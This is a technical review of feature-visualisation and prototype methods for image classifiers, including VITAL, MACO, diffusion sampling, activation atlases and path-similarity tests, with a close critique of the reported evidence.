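The main test used five ImageNet classifiers. As an independent check, CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, classified the pictures, and the score was how often it picked the right one of the 1,000 classes. The comparison below includes Plug-In Inversion, a method that relies on random transformations, and real photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly.

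| Images made from | Photographs | Fourier | MACO | Plug-In Inversion | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 12.9% | 17.5% | 66.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 70.6% | 4.9% | 9.3% | 11.0% | 58.7% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 65.7% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 2.0% | 63.5% |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 15.7% | 68.2% |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8% | 10.3% | 17.5% | 38.5% | 56.0% |

The last two rows are for large vision transformers, and VITAL is the only method here that gives mostly recognisable images for both. It still fails on some classes of ViT-L-32, such as scorpion and water snake. The 58 participants in a user study also found its images easier to understand than those of the rival methods. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate a class image, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO. It takes two to three minutes to generate an image for an inner unit.

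VITAL has a large advantage in this comparison, though, because it starts from 50 photographs of the class, while MACO uses only an average spectrum. VITAL tested how much the photographs matter by adding images from outside the class to the reference set for ResNet50. With 5, 10 and 20 such images, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%. ResNet50 itself still assigned at least 99.8% of the pictures to the intended class, so its own classification does not show when a picture contains material from outside the class.

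The figures for MACO also need some caution. Görgün and colleagues reported that ResNet50 recognised only 29.4% of the MACO images made for its own classes. Fel and colleagues had reported that six classifiers recognised at least 82% of the MACO images made from a different network, ResNetV2. The two papers used different networks and image sizes, but a gap this wide suggests that MACO's results depend heavily on the settings. VITAL's lead may be smaller when MACO is better tuned.

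VITAL's realism apparently doesn't weaken the activation of inner units. VITAL compared generated images with the 50 photographs that most activated each of 90 ResNet50 units. On average, its images activated the unit more strongly than the photographs in about 56% of comparisons, against 26% for MACO and 31% for the Fourier method. It is odd that MACO and the Fourier method, which are built to maximise activation, usually produced weaker activations than the photographs. This may be another sign that the settings didn't suit them.

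### Sampling from a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. Applied repeatedly to pure noise, it produces a new image. To use it as a prior, a program also pushes the image at each step towards a higher activation in the network being visualised. Görgün and colleagues consider this a promising way to get photorealistic images, but warn that the diffusion model may add artefacts of its own.

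Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, a preprint from May 2026, offer a theory of what such a method should produce. They first note that maximising f(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the peak of a probability distribution proportional to

$$e^{f(x)} \cdot e^{-\lambda R(x)}$$

The second factor is an assumption about which images are common. Penalising total variation, for example, amounts to assuming that smooth images are more common than rough ones. The image at the peak of a distribution can be very different from a typical image drawn from it.

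They therefore look for a whole distribution q of images instead of a single one. It should stay as close as possible to the distribution p of natural images while reaching an average activation of at least m:

$$\min_q \; \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{q}[f(x)] \ge m$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The constraint is "soft" because individual images may fall below m as long as the average does not. The solution is

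$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta f(x)}$$

where β ≥ 0 depends on m.

Suppose there are only three kinds of image. Kind A makes up 90% of natural images and gives the unit an activation of 0, B makes up 9% and gives 1, and C makes up 1% and gives 2. With β = 2.3, each additional unit of activation multiplies an image's weight by about ten. The weights of the three kinds become 0.9, 0.9 and 1, so the samples contain about 32% A, 32% B and 36% C. Maximisation would show only C. Collecting all natural images with an activation of at least 1 would give 90% B, which only just meets the threshold, and 10% C.

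In one real case, a feature looked different at different activations. At low activation, its samples showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court. At high activation, they consistently contained a tennis ball. A single maximised image would probably have left out the court.

The EnergyDPS sampler uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet as p. At each step it estimates what the finished image will look like, computes the gradient of the unit's activation for that estimate, and adds the gradient to the image. Sampling exactly from q would require a correction that is intractable in general. The proof covers exact sampling, which EnergyDPS only approximates.

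They tested it on 100 randomly chosen features of a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, trained on a middle layer of the image network DINOv3. They compared it with other methods, including DiffExplainer, which optimises the text prompt of an image generator instead of the image. They argue that a prompt can't express features that are hard to put into words. They tuned all methods to similar activations, between 15.3 and 16.5, and scored the pictures with two automatic measures of image quality, QualiCLIP and NRQM. Higher scores are better on both.

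| Method | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline labelled MACO | 0.423 | 4.49 | 48 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.326 | 6.75 | 217 |
| EnergyDPS | 0.579 | 6.78 | 96 |

EnergyDPS has clearly the best QualiCLIP score, but its NRQM score is about the same as DiffExplainer's. Four people also rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept. EnergyDPS averaged 2.88, the MACO baseline 2.02 and DiffExplainer 1.79.

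It is doubtful whether that baseline is MACO. The paper cites Fel and colleagues, but its appendix expands the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describes optimising pixels directly while encouraging stability under simple transformations. It mentions neither fixed magnitudes nor phases, which are the core of the original method. The first row of the table is therefore safer to read as a result for some form of pixel optimisation than as evidence against MACO. The experiment doesn't settle anything about vision transformers either, since the paper reports using a ResNeXt, which is convolutional.

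The quality scores are also limited because they measure whether a picture looks good, and a diffusion model is trained to make good-looking pictures. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with a diffusion model trained only on photographs of faces, a poor prior for features learned from ImageNet. QualiCLIP fell to 0.479 and NRQM to 6.74. They take the drop as evidence that a narrow prior distorts the explanation, which seems right. But even these pictures scored higher than the pixel-optimisation baseline on both measures, so a good score does not guarantee that the prior suits the network.

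A high activation is no assurance either. Another experiment added a second push to EnergyDPS, towards images that CLIP matched with a description of a great white shark. Across four samples, the match with the description rose about tenfold and the content of the images changed markedly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7.

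## Averaging images and activations

A mean prototype comes from many photographs of one class, or many that activate one unit. The average can be taken over the pixels of the photographs, the pixels of several synthesised images, or the activations that the photographs cause at a chosen layer. Averaging pixels gives an image directly, but averaging activations gives a list of numbers, which takes a further optimisation to turn into a picture.

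Averaging images before passing them through a network can give a different result from averaging their activations. The average image may fail to activate a unit that every original image activates. For example, suppose a unit computes the absolute difference between two pixels. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give an activation of 1, so the average activation is 1. The average image is (0.5, 0.5), which gives an activation of 0.

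### Why averaged pixels blur

Take three rows of five pixels, each with one bright pixel in a slightly different place: 0 1 0 0 0, then 0 0 1 0 0, then 0 0 0 1 0. Their average is 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0. The bright pixel has spread over three positions and lost two thirds of its brightness. In general, if an object o appears shifted by s pixels in a share p(s) of the photographs, the average at position i is

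$$\bar{x}_i = \sum_s p(s)\, o_{i-s}$$

This is equivalent to blurring the object with a filter whose weights are p(s). Photographs of cars also differ in size, angle and colour, which blurs the average further. The average keeps only what most of the photographs have in the same place, such as blue at the top and green at the bottom.

Averaging several synthesised images partly cancels noise that differs from run to run. With 16 runs, independent noise shrinks to a quarter of its original strength, but a pattern that lands in a different place in every run shrinks to a sixteenth. The average can be useless for a complex cell, which responds to stripes wherever the bands fall. If one image has light bands where another has dark ones, the two average to plain grey.

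### Turning activations back into an image

Whether averaging activations avoids the blur of averaged images depends on the layer. A convolutional layer preserves spatial positions, so averaging its activations position by position still mixes a wheel in one photograph with the road in another, although small shifts matter less on a coarser grid. Ways to avoid this include using a fully connected layer, whose activations have no spatial position, or pooling activations from single positions. Where labels outline the objects, the pooling can be limited to positions inside them.

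Feature inversion then searches for an image that causes the averaged activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, developed it to recover a single photograph from its activations, but the target can just as well be an average. With a(x) for the activations that image x causes and ā for the target, the method minimises

$$\frac{\lVert a(x) - \bar{a} \rVert^2}{\lVert \bar{a} \rVert^2} + \lambda R(x)$$

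The loop is the same as for gradient ascent, but with the sign reversed so that each step reduces the mismatch. Dividing by the squared length of the target keeps the mismatch on a similar scale at every layer. For R, Mahendran and Vedaldi combined total variation with the sum of the sixth powers of the pixel values. This sum penalises extreme values heavily but hardly affects moderate ones.

Many images can fit the same target activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the 1,000 numbers that a close copy of AlexNet computes just before the softmax, and obtained five visibly different images that were practically equivalent for the network. Inverting an average likewise produces only one of the images that fit it. There may also be no image that produces the average exactly, and then the mismatch never reaches zero.

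Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to predict pixels directly from activations. They trained it on squared error, so its output is also an average, taken over all the photographs that fit the activations. If a pixel is black (0) in half of those photographs and white (1) in the other half, a guess of g has an expected error of g²/2 + (1 − g)²/2, which is smallest at g = 0.5. The blur in the output shows how much the photographs differ.

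This second network recovered the colours and the rough positions of large objects even from AlexNet's class scores. Mahendran and Vedaldi's images from the higher layers are sharper but preserve neither. So a sharp image from feature inversion can have the wrong colours and layout even when the activations contain information about them.

### Two kinds of image in one average

Suppose half the images in a class have the features (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), as red and green peppers might. The mean is (0.5, 0.5), which matches neither kind. This mismatch may not show in the class score. If the logit is the sum of the two features, for example, red peppers, green peppers and the mean all score 1.

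The image produced by inverting such a mean is hard to predict. The blog post *Playing with Vision Embeddings* gives some examples from DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. It uses a version that turns each image into 384 numbers, finds feature directions with a sparse autoencoder, and makes images whose activations point in a chosen direction. The midpoint between "corn kernels" and "triumphal arch" gave an arch made of corn, and the midpoint between "corn kernels" and "screws" gave screws lying on corn. These are a few striking cases from one small model, and the features come from unrelated objects, not one class. But they make it plausible that an inverted class mean can show an object that appears in none of the photographs.

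### Multifaceted feature visualisation

Some units respond to several kinds of image, and for these a single average is a poor summary. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune sort the images into kinds first. They call each kind a facet. For a class output of CaffeNet, the procedure is:

1. Take all the training photographs of the class, about 1,300.
2. Record the activations each one causes in the last hidden layer, 4,096 numbers per photograph.
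3. Reduce these to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and then to two with t-SNE, which puts similar photographs close together on a plane.
4. Divide the plane into ten clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places ten centres so that the points lie close to their nearest centre.
5. In each cluster, average the pixels of the 15 photographs nearest the centre.
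6. Run gradient ascent on the class output, starting from that average instead of from noise.

Photographs are grouped by the activations they produce in the network, then averaged pixel by pixel. The average serves only as a starting point, so its blur does little harm. Averaging 15 photographs worked best among the group sizes tested, which ranged from 1 to 200.

For "grocery store", the ten starts produced rows of produce in different colours, a scene with a cashier, and the front of the shop seen from the car park. For "movie theater", they produced rows of seats inside and the front of the building by day and by night. The classifier ranked "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" second for some of the grocery store pictures, which is understandable because many training photographs of the class show little except fruit.

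In a further experiment, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune blended two photographs from different clusters in eight proportions and started the ascent from each blend. Most results showed one kind of image or the other. For example, a blend of ostrich heads against the sky and ostriches on a grassy plain led to one of those scenes, not a combination. When a mixed average is the starting point, the ascent can therefore move to either kind, whereas when it is the target, feature inversion pulls the image towards the mixture itself.

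Sometimes the starting image had little influence on the result. The ascent produced a whole pepper whether it started from stuffed peppers or cut-open ones. The unit may not respond to the stuffing, or whole peppers may be so common in the training data that the ascent reaches them from almost any starting image. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

The method also works on hidden units, using the 1,000 of 50,000 validation images that activate the unit most. In the first two layers, a unit's facets looked alike. From the third layer on, they differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in later layers in the number and type of objects.

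In the two hidden fully connected layers, different facets often produced the same visualisation. For one unit, starting images as different as a white photocopier and a truck led to the same "yellow dog". Another unit responded to turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks, but every starting image led to something like a turtle with goggles. An attribution method highlighted round, goggle-like shapes in the photographs. The paper does not establish whether the unit combines several unrelated concepts or responds to one detail that all these photographs share.

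Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune take the natural colours and coherent scenes in their pictures as evidence that the classifier has learned the global structure and context of objects. This evidence is weak because the starting image already contains the colours and layout of real photographs. In their milk can example, the ascent produced a can with no setting when it began without an averaged image. When the starting image contained a blurry brown surface, the ascent turned that surface into a table. The unit can evidently still respond strongly when a table is present, but the table came from the photographs. The method also can't show how many facets a unit has, since they chose ten clusters by hand and it then produces ten pictures whether the unit has two facets or thirty.

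### Activation atlases

Multifaceted feature visualisation examines one unit at a time, but in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) map a whole layer. They ran a million random ImageNet training images through GoogLeNet and recorded the activations at one random position per image, avoiding the edges, which gave a million vectors of several hundred numbers each. They used UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, to arrange the vectors on a plane with similar ones close together. They then laid a grid over the plane, averaged the vectors in each cell and turned each average into a small picture.

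Their version of feature inversion matches the direction of the average but not its length. With v for the averaged vector and h for the activations of the image being optimised, they maximise

$$(h \cdot v)\,\cos(h, v)^n$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. Take v = (0.5, 0.5). The activations (10, 0) have a dot product of 5 with v, and (4, 4) have only 4, so the dot product alone would favour an image with just one of the two features. The cosines are about 0.71 and 1. With n = 2 the scores become 2.5 and 4, and the image with both features wins.

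Carter and colleagues also label each cell with the class whose logit its activations raise most. They estimate this effect by multiplying the activations by the gradient of the logit.

In a middle layer, the map has regions for animal heads, fur, legs, ground, water, text, people and fruit, and these regions blend into each other. Sand and water are separate there, and both raise the logit for "sandbar". In the last layer before the logits, a single cell shows both. For "fireboat", the middle layer has separate cells for windows, cranes and water.

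Carter and colleagues also tested predictions drawn from the atlas. One cell that raised the logit for "great white shark" looked partly like a baseball, perhaps because red stitching resembles teeth in a pink mouth. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the classifier's first choice changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball". They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class, and about two in five photographs changed to the predicted class. Choosing the best corner and size for each patch raised this to about one in two. These tests are better evidence than a convincing picture, because the predictions could have failed. But they tested only one network, and not every pair of classes yielded a patch that worked.

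A cell can contain vectors that are close on the plane but not in the original space, and averaging them causes the same problem as with the two kinds of pepper. Larger cells make this more likely, and Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen cell size can hide important features. They also tried averaging within k-means clusters of the original vectors, which doesn't use the plane, but those pictures looked worse and were harder to interpret. The atlas shows only activations that occur in the sampled photographs, and the atlases of two networks can't be compared because similar features appear in different places.

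### Why a mean looks typical

Suppose that each image is a vector of d independent numbers, each with variance 1. In each dimension, the expected squared distance from a sample to the mean is 1. Between two samples it is 2, because both vary. Adding up the dimensions gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2 = d, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - y \rVert^2 = 2d$$

With 512 dimensions, a sample is about 22.6 from the mean and 32 from another sample. By any measure based on average distance, the mean is therefore more typical than any real sample, even though no sample is close to it. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the distance to the mean has a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so practically all samples lie in a thin shell around the mean.

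Real activations also form this shell. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, measured how far CLIP's 512-number image vectors lie from their mean on a standard set of photographs. The distance averaged 7.59, with a standard deviation of 0.44, and no image was close to the mean. They also found that an image's average similarity to all the others correlates almost perfectly (0.9998) with its similarity to the mean. For vectors of equal length, this follows from simple algebra, because the average of many dot products is the dot product with the average. A score of this kind will therefore always favour the mean, which matters when the mean activation is the standard for judging a synthesised image.

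A class mean can still work very well for classification. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, assigned each ImageNet photograph to the class whose mean, scaled to length 1, had the largest dot product with the photograph's activations. They left the photograph itself out of the mean. With the largest DINOv3 model, this method picked the correct class out of 1,000 85.5% of the time, although the photographs were about 1.5 times as far from their class mean as the mean was from zero.

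That is possible because there are 4,096 dimensions. A deviation 1.5 times as long as the mean, in a random direction, has a component of only about 1.5/√4096 ≈ 0.02 along any given class mean, so random deviations would cause almost no errors. Avidan and colleagues confirmed this by randomly rotating the deviations of each class without changing their lengths, which raised accuracy to 100%. The actual errors come from deviations that point towards a few rival classes. For "leopard" these include "snow leopard" and "jaguar", and for "king crab" they include "plate", presumably because some of the images show crabs served as food.

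Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, rotated the activations of 21 supervised image classifiers into a common space and measured how similarly the networks represented each photograph. Photographs closer to their class mean had more similar representations across networks, while those with low similarity tended to be cluttered or atypical. The researchers found no significant relation between this similarity and human ratings of how memorable, nameable or recognisable an image was. An image near the mean is therefore a reasonable choice for comparing networks, but may not be the clearest example for a person.

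### One mean or several

One mean is enough when a class varies continuously around a centre. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) uses three invented kinds of creature that each morph gradually between two extremes. In the features of a ResNet, similarity to the midpoint image fell smoothly and evenly towards both ends. The researchers chose the ranges to be smooth, so the result illustrates the easy case but gives little evidence of how common such classes are.

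Distances to the mean are a poor way to detect the harder case. Suppose two equally common kinds of image in 512 dimensions each have variance 1 in every dimension, and their centres are 10 apart, so they hardly overlap. The expected squared distance from an image to the centre of its own kind is 512, and to the overall mean it is 512 + 5² = 537. The overall mean is only 5% worse by this measure, although it lies in the gap between the two kinds. Projecting the images onto the line through the two centres would reveal the gap. Principal component analysis can find that line from enough images, because the variance along it is 1 + 5² = 26, compared with 1 in every perpendicular direction.

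Clustering also makes each mean less accurate, because it is computed from fewer images. The average of n samples has an expected squared distance of d/n from the true mean, so splitting 16 photographs into four groups of four raises the error from d/16 to d/4. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) uses 16 photographs per class and keeps a single mean for this reason. Its performance stopped improving beyond four photographs. The single mean helped less on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, when it was computed from a biased selection of photographs. The paper suggests separate k-means averages for such classes, but leaves how many to use for future work.

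## Class prototypes tested against photographs

An optimiser produces a synthesised prototype by searching for an image with a high class score. The prototype may activate quite different units from a photograph with the same score, in which case it is a poor guide to how the network handles photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, first circulated in 2023, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in one classifier and found it large. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) replied in *Prototype Generation* with a method whose images, by a related measure, are closer to the class average than a typical photograph is.

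### Path similarity

To compare two images, run both through the network and record every activation in one layer, which means one number for each channel at each position. Spearman's rank correlation replaces the activations with their ranks and measures how well the two rankings agree. For n activations without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between the two ranks of the same activation. Suppose four neurons respond to a cat photograph with 1, 2, 5 and 9, and to another image with 3, 2, 8 and 6. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 4, 3. Every difference is 1, so ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. Repeating the calculation for each layer gives the path similarity of the two images.

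The rank correlation depends only on the order of the activations, so ρ would still be 0.6 if all four activations of the second image were ten times as large. A difference of this size is realistic, because *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports that synthesised images almost always produced activations about ten times as large as those from photographs.

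Position, however, strongly affects the correlation. If a channel responds to a cat on the left with 9, 3, 2, 1 and to a cat on the right with 1, 2, 3, 9, the correlation is −1, although the channel detected a cat both times. Two photographs of the same class can therefore have a low correlation, so a raw value means little without something to compare it with.

Geirhos and colleagues use two baselines, the average correlation between photographs of the same class and the average between photographs of different classes. The normalised score of a visualisation is

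$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

where the first term compares visualisations with photographs of the class they are meant to show. A score of 1 means that a "cat" visualisation is as similar to cat photographs as they are to each other, and 0 means that it is no more similar to them than photographs of other things are. The scale becomes very sensitive where the two baselines nearly coincide. With baselines of 0.21 and 0.20, a change of 0.005 in the raw correlation moves the score by half the scale. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the baselines differed by less than 0.01.

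### The result for InceptionV1

The researchers tested InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, on ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with ten visualisations per class made using Olah and colleagues' 2017 method. They chose class outputs because it is known what these units should respond to, unlike units in hidden layers. They left out photographs that the network misclassified. They compared only a sample of the image pairs because they estimated that comparing them all would take about 1,800 years.

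The normalised score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, activations from a cat visualisation resembled those from cat photographs about as little as activations from flower or pizza photographs did. Two other similarity measures, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, showed the same pattern.

The low scores in the middle layers are a problem, because Olah and colleagues describe those layers as responding to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should contain the parts of a cat. Low scores in the earliest layers are less worrying, because those layers respond to edges and textures, which a visualisation could reasonably draw differently from a photograph.

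Geirhos and colleagues checked whether any unusual image would score badly, using photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet, and NINCO, which shows only things outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, NINCO photographs of the same kind of thing were far more similar to each other than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs of their class. Unfamiliar content alone evidently doesn't produce scores this low, although the visualisations may be further from ordinary ImageNet photographs than NINCO photographs are.

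Geirhos and colleagues call passing their test necessary but not sufficient for a visualisation to be trustworthy. Suppose the training photographs always show cows on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test and still mislead the viewer about what the unit responds to.

It is also doubtful that the condition is strictly necessary. The correlation counts every activation in a layer, including those that don't affect the class score. Cow photographs share grass and sky, so a picture that showed only what raises the "cow" logit would be less similar to them because it leaves these out. But it should still be more similar to cow photographs than a photograph of a pizza is. In most layers of InceptionV1, the visualisations were no more similar to photographs of their own class than photographs of other classes were, so the objection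 to them stands.

### Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow, of the company Leap Laboratories, presented their reply at a workshop of the NeurIPS conference in 2023. They define a prototype as an input that maximises a class logit while keeping the network's internal activations close to those from natural images. The algorithm itself uses no photographs:

1. Fill an image of 224 × 224 pixels with random colours.
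2. Adjust the pixels until the network gives every class roughly the same probability, which is about 0.1% each for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. This stops the random start from favouring some classes.
3. Apply a random affine transformation, which rescales the image by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, rotates it by up to 180 degrees and shifts it by up to half its width and height. Normalise the colours as the network expects.
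4. Compute the loss, which is the negative of the target logit plus a penalty on large differences between neighbouring pixels, much like total variation.
5. Update the pixels with Adam at a rate of 0.05, and go back to step 3 until 512 steps are complete.

The transformations are much stronger than those Olah and colleagues used. Because the image has to work at every angle, it can't show whether the network's response depends on which way up an object is.

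Tagade and Rumbelow compared their images with those from Lucent, a public implementation of the 2017 method, for three classes on ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier. Each figure is the rank correlation with the mean activations of the class, averaged over all layers.

| Class | Prototype Generation | Lucent |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito net | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Alaskan malamute | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Flute | 0.54 | 0.31 |

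In their larger test on the same network, photographs of the wrong class averaged 0.41, and all three Lucent images scored below that. So the reply also supports the original objection to the 2017 method, on a second network.

They blame the Fourier version of gradient ascent for Lucent's poor scores and adjust the pixels directly instead. But their method also adds the balancing step and the penalty and uses stronger transformations, and they report no comparison that changes only the Fourier step. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) gives some reason to doubt their explanation, because it alters photographs by gradient ascent in Fourier space and its images score very well on path similarity. Those scores may be due to starting from photographs, so the role of the Fourier step remains open.

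Leap Labs' *Leap Interpretability Engine*, a software package that generates prototypes, has different defaults. It skips the balancing step, starts from a uniform image and takes 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.005. Under the instructions, users set the penalty by eye, lowering it if the prototype is blurry and raising it if it is noisy. A prototype from the package therefore needs its own similarity test.

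### Closeness to the average photograph

The claim that Tagade and Rumbelow set out to test is a strong one. In every layer, they propose, a prototype's activations should be closer to the class's mean activations than those of any single photograph. They generated prototypes for 11 random ImageNet classes on ResNet-18 and InceptionV1, and approximated each class mean with 100 photographs. These are the average rank correlations with that mean, over all layers and classes:

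| Input | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 0.54 ± 0.06 | 0.56 ± 0.07 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.05 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.40 ± 0.06 |

On the normalised scale, the prototypes average about 1.4 for ResNet-18 and 1.6 for InceptionV1. These averages come from raw differences of only 0.04 and 0.06, about as large as the spread of the figures, so it is safer to conclude that the prototypes match photographs on this measure than that they score higher.

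For rank correlation, the strong claim held in only 38 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 147 of 224 layers of InceptionV1. Tagade and Rumbelow also write that prototypes had higher path similarity than photographs in all layers of ResNet-18, which is hard to reconcile with the count of 38. They may be describing the curve in their chart, which they smoothed over ten neighbouring layers.

They also measured the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences from the mean activations ā:

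$$D(x) = \sum_i \lvert a_i(x) - \bar{a}_i \rvert$$

Distance from the mean, unlike a rank correlation, depends on the size of the activations. In 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 layers of InceptionV1, the prototypes were closer to the mean than photographs of the same class were on average. The prototypes are therefore unlikely to produce activations ten times too large throughout the network, as many synthesised images do.

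However, Tagade and Rumbelow's tests can't be compared directly with the test they were responding to, by Geirhos and colleagues, who compared images in pairs. Tagade and Rumbelow compared each image with an average. An average is closer to most images than they are to each other, so an input whose activations are close to the average has an advantage whether or not it shows the class well.

The L1 distance can even favour a blank input. Suppose a channel has ten positions and each photograph activates it at just one of them, with a value of 10, equally often at each position. The mean activation is then 1 everywhere. A photograph's distance from the mean is 9 + 9 × 1 = 18, but an image that doesn't activate the channel has a distance of only 10. Real prototypes are not blank, since the optimiser raises their logits. Measuring the same distance for a blurred photograph or a prototype of the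 wrong class would show how much of the closeness is specific to the class, but Tagade and Rumbelow report neither control.

The evidence is weakened further because the settings were tuned on the same measure used in the test. They were chosen from 125 combinations of rescaling, rotation and shift, using a single class, goldfish, on ResNet-18. The chosen combination gave the prototype with the highest rank correlation with the mean activations of 100 photographs. Goldfish wasn't among the 11 test classes, and the settings also worked on InceptionV1, so a lucky fit to one class is not the main worry. A high test score confirms that the tuning carried over to other classes, but it is not separate evidence that the pictures are faithful.

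The measure also could not distinguish between the best settings. The top five combinations scored between 0.560 and 0.564, although their rotations ranged from 30 to 180 degrees and their shifts from 10% to 50% of the image. Tagade and Rumbelow note that these settings change how a prototype looks. If visibly different goldfish prototypes have nearly the same path similarity, choosing which to trust requires another criterion.

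Generated images can be close to photographs in a network's features and still be hard to recognise. Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses feature statistics. On ResNet50, DeepInversion had the better FID (36 against 59), so its images were closer to real photographs in the network's last features. But CLIP classified only 30% of them correctly, against 67% for VITAL. On a map of the activations for five dog breeds, DeepInversion's images landed in the correct clusters, yet the researchers found it hard to see a dog in them.

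### Gowns and mortarboards

A better way to test a prototype is to use it to make a prediction that could turn out false. Tagade and Rumbelow did this with two ResNet-18 classes, "academic gown" and "mortarboard" (the flat square cap worn with the gown).

The gown prototype prominently showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that ResNet-18 would recognise gowns better on lighter-skinned people. They collected 50 photographs of lighter-skinned wearers and 50 of darker-skinned wearers from the internet, and tried to match the two groups on image quality, setting and size. Accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned wearers and 60% for darker-skinned wearers, and the average probability of "academic gown" was 0.62 and 0.54 respectively. They report that lighter-skinned people are over-represented in the ImageNet training photographs.

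The difference is in the predicted direction, but the groups are small. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.725 \times 0.275}{50} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{50}} \approx 0.094$$

The gap of 0.125 is thus about 1.3 standard errors. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance nearly one time in five. With about 110 photographs per group, the same gap would be two standard errors.

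The 72.5% figure also does not fit a group of 50 photographs, because it would mean 36.25 were correct. Both percentages would fit groups of 40 (29 and 24 correct), but the gap would then be only 1.2 standard errors. Even a reliable gap could come from other differences between the two sets of internet photographs. Changing only the skin tone in the same photographs would be a more direct test.

The second prediction fared better. The gown prototype had a clear face and the mortarboard prototype only a faint one, so Tagade and Rumbelow predicted that ResNet-18 would mistake mortarboards for academic gowns when a face was in the picture. They made sure that none of the photographs with faces contained a gown.

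| Photographs | Accuracy | Probability of "mortarboard" | Probability of "academic gown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortarboard without a face | 92.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Mortarboard with a face | 70.5% | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The paper doesn't give the number of photographs. If each group had 50, the difference in accuracy would be about 2.9 standard errors. The prediction also included which class would gain, and the average probability of that class rose fivefold.

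The face itself may not have been responsible. A cap on someone's head may appear smaller or at a different angle than a cap photographed alone, and a face usually comes with a neck and shoulders. Pasting faces next to the same caps would separate the effect of the face from these other differences, much as Carter and colleagues pasted a baseball onto photographs of a whale.

Someone might also have made both predictions without seeing a prototype. People wear gowns and mortarboards together at graduations, and a photograph of a gown usually includes the person wearing it, so confusion between the two classes is an obvious guess. Someone might have suspected the skin-tone bias after a few minutes with the training photographs. Tagade and Rumbelow present their method as a way to find failures without going through a dataset, but they didn't compare it with the guesses of a person who had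 only the class names or a handful of photographs. It is also unclear how many prototypes they looked at before choosing these two.

They concede that they have no proof their prototypes will be useful for every network and task, and that they don't address the deliberately manipulated networks that Geirhos and colleagues built to produce misleading visualisations. They answer the objection that no such image can guarantee how a network will behave elsewhere by saying that test sets can't guarantee it either, and they recommend using prototypes alongside test sets.

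### Follow-ups

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the 11-class test. *Feature Accentuation* comes closest, applying path similarity to another new method. The method starts from a photograph and raises the activation of a chosen unit, while a penalty keeps the activations in one of the network's layers close to those of the original. Ordinary visualisations again scored badly, but the altered photographs were more similar to photographs of the target class than those photographs were to each other.

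The researchers call images that score above 1 "supernatural". Such an image differs from a typical photograph and may exaggerate what the photographs of a class have in common. The score also depended on λ. With a very large λ, similarity was excellent in early layers but fell in later ones, and with λ at zero the images drifted towards ordinary visualisations.

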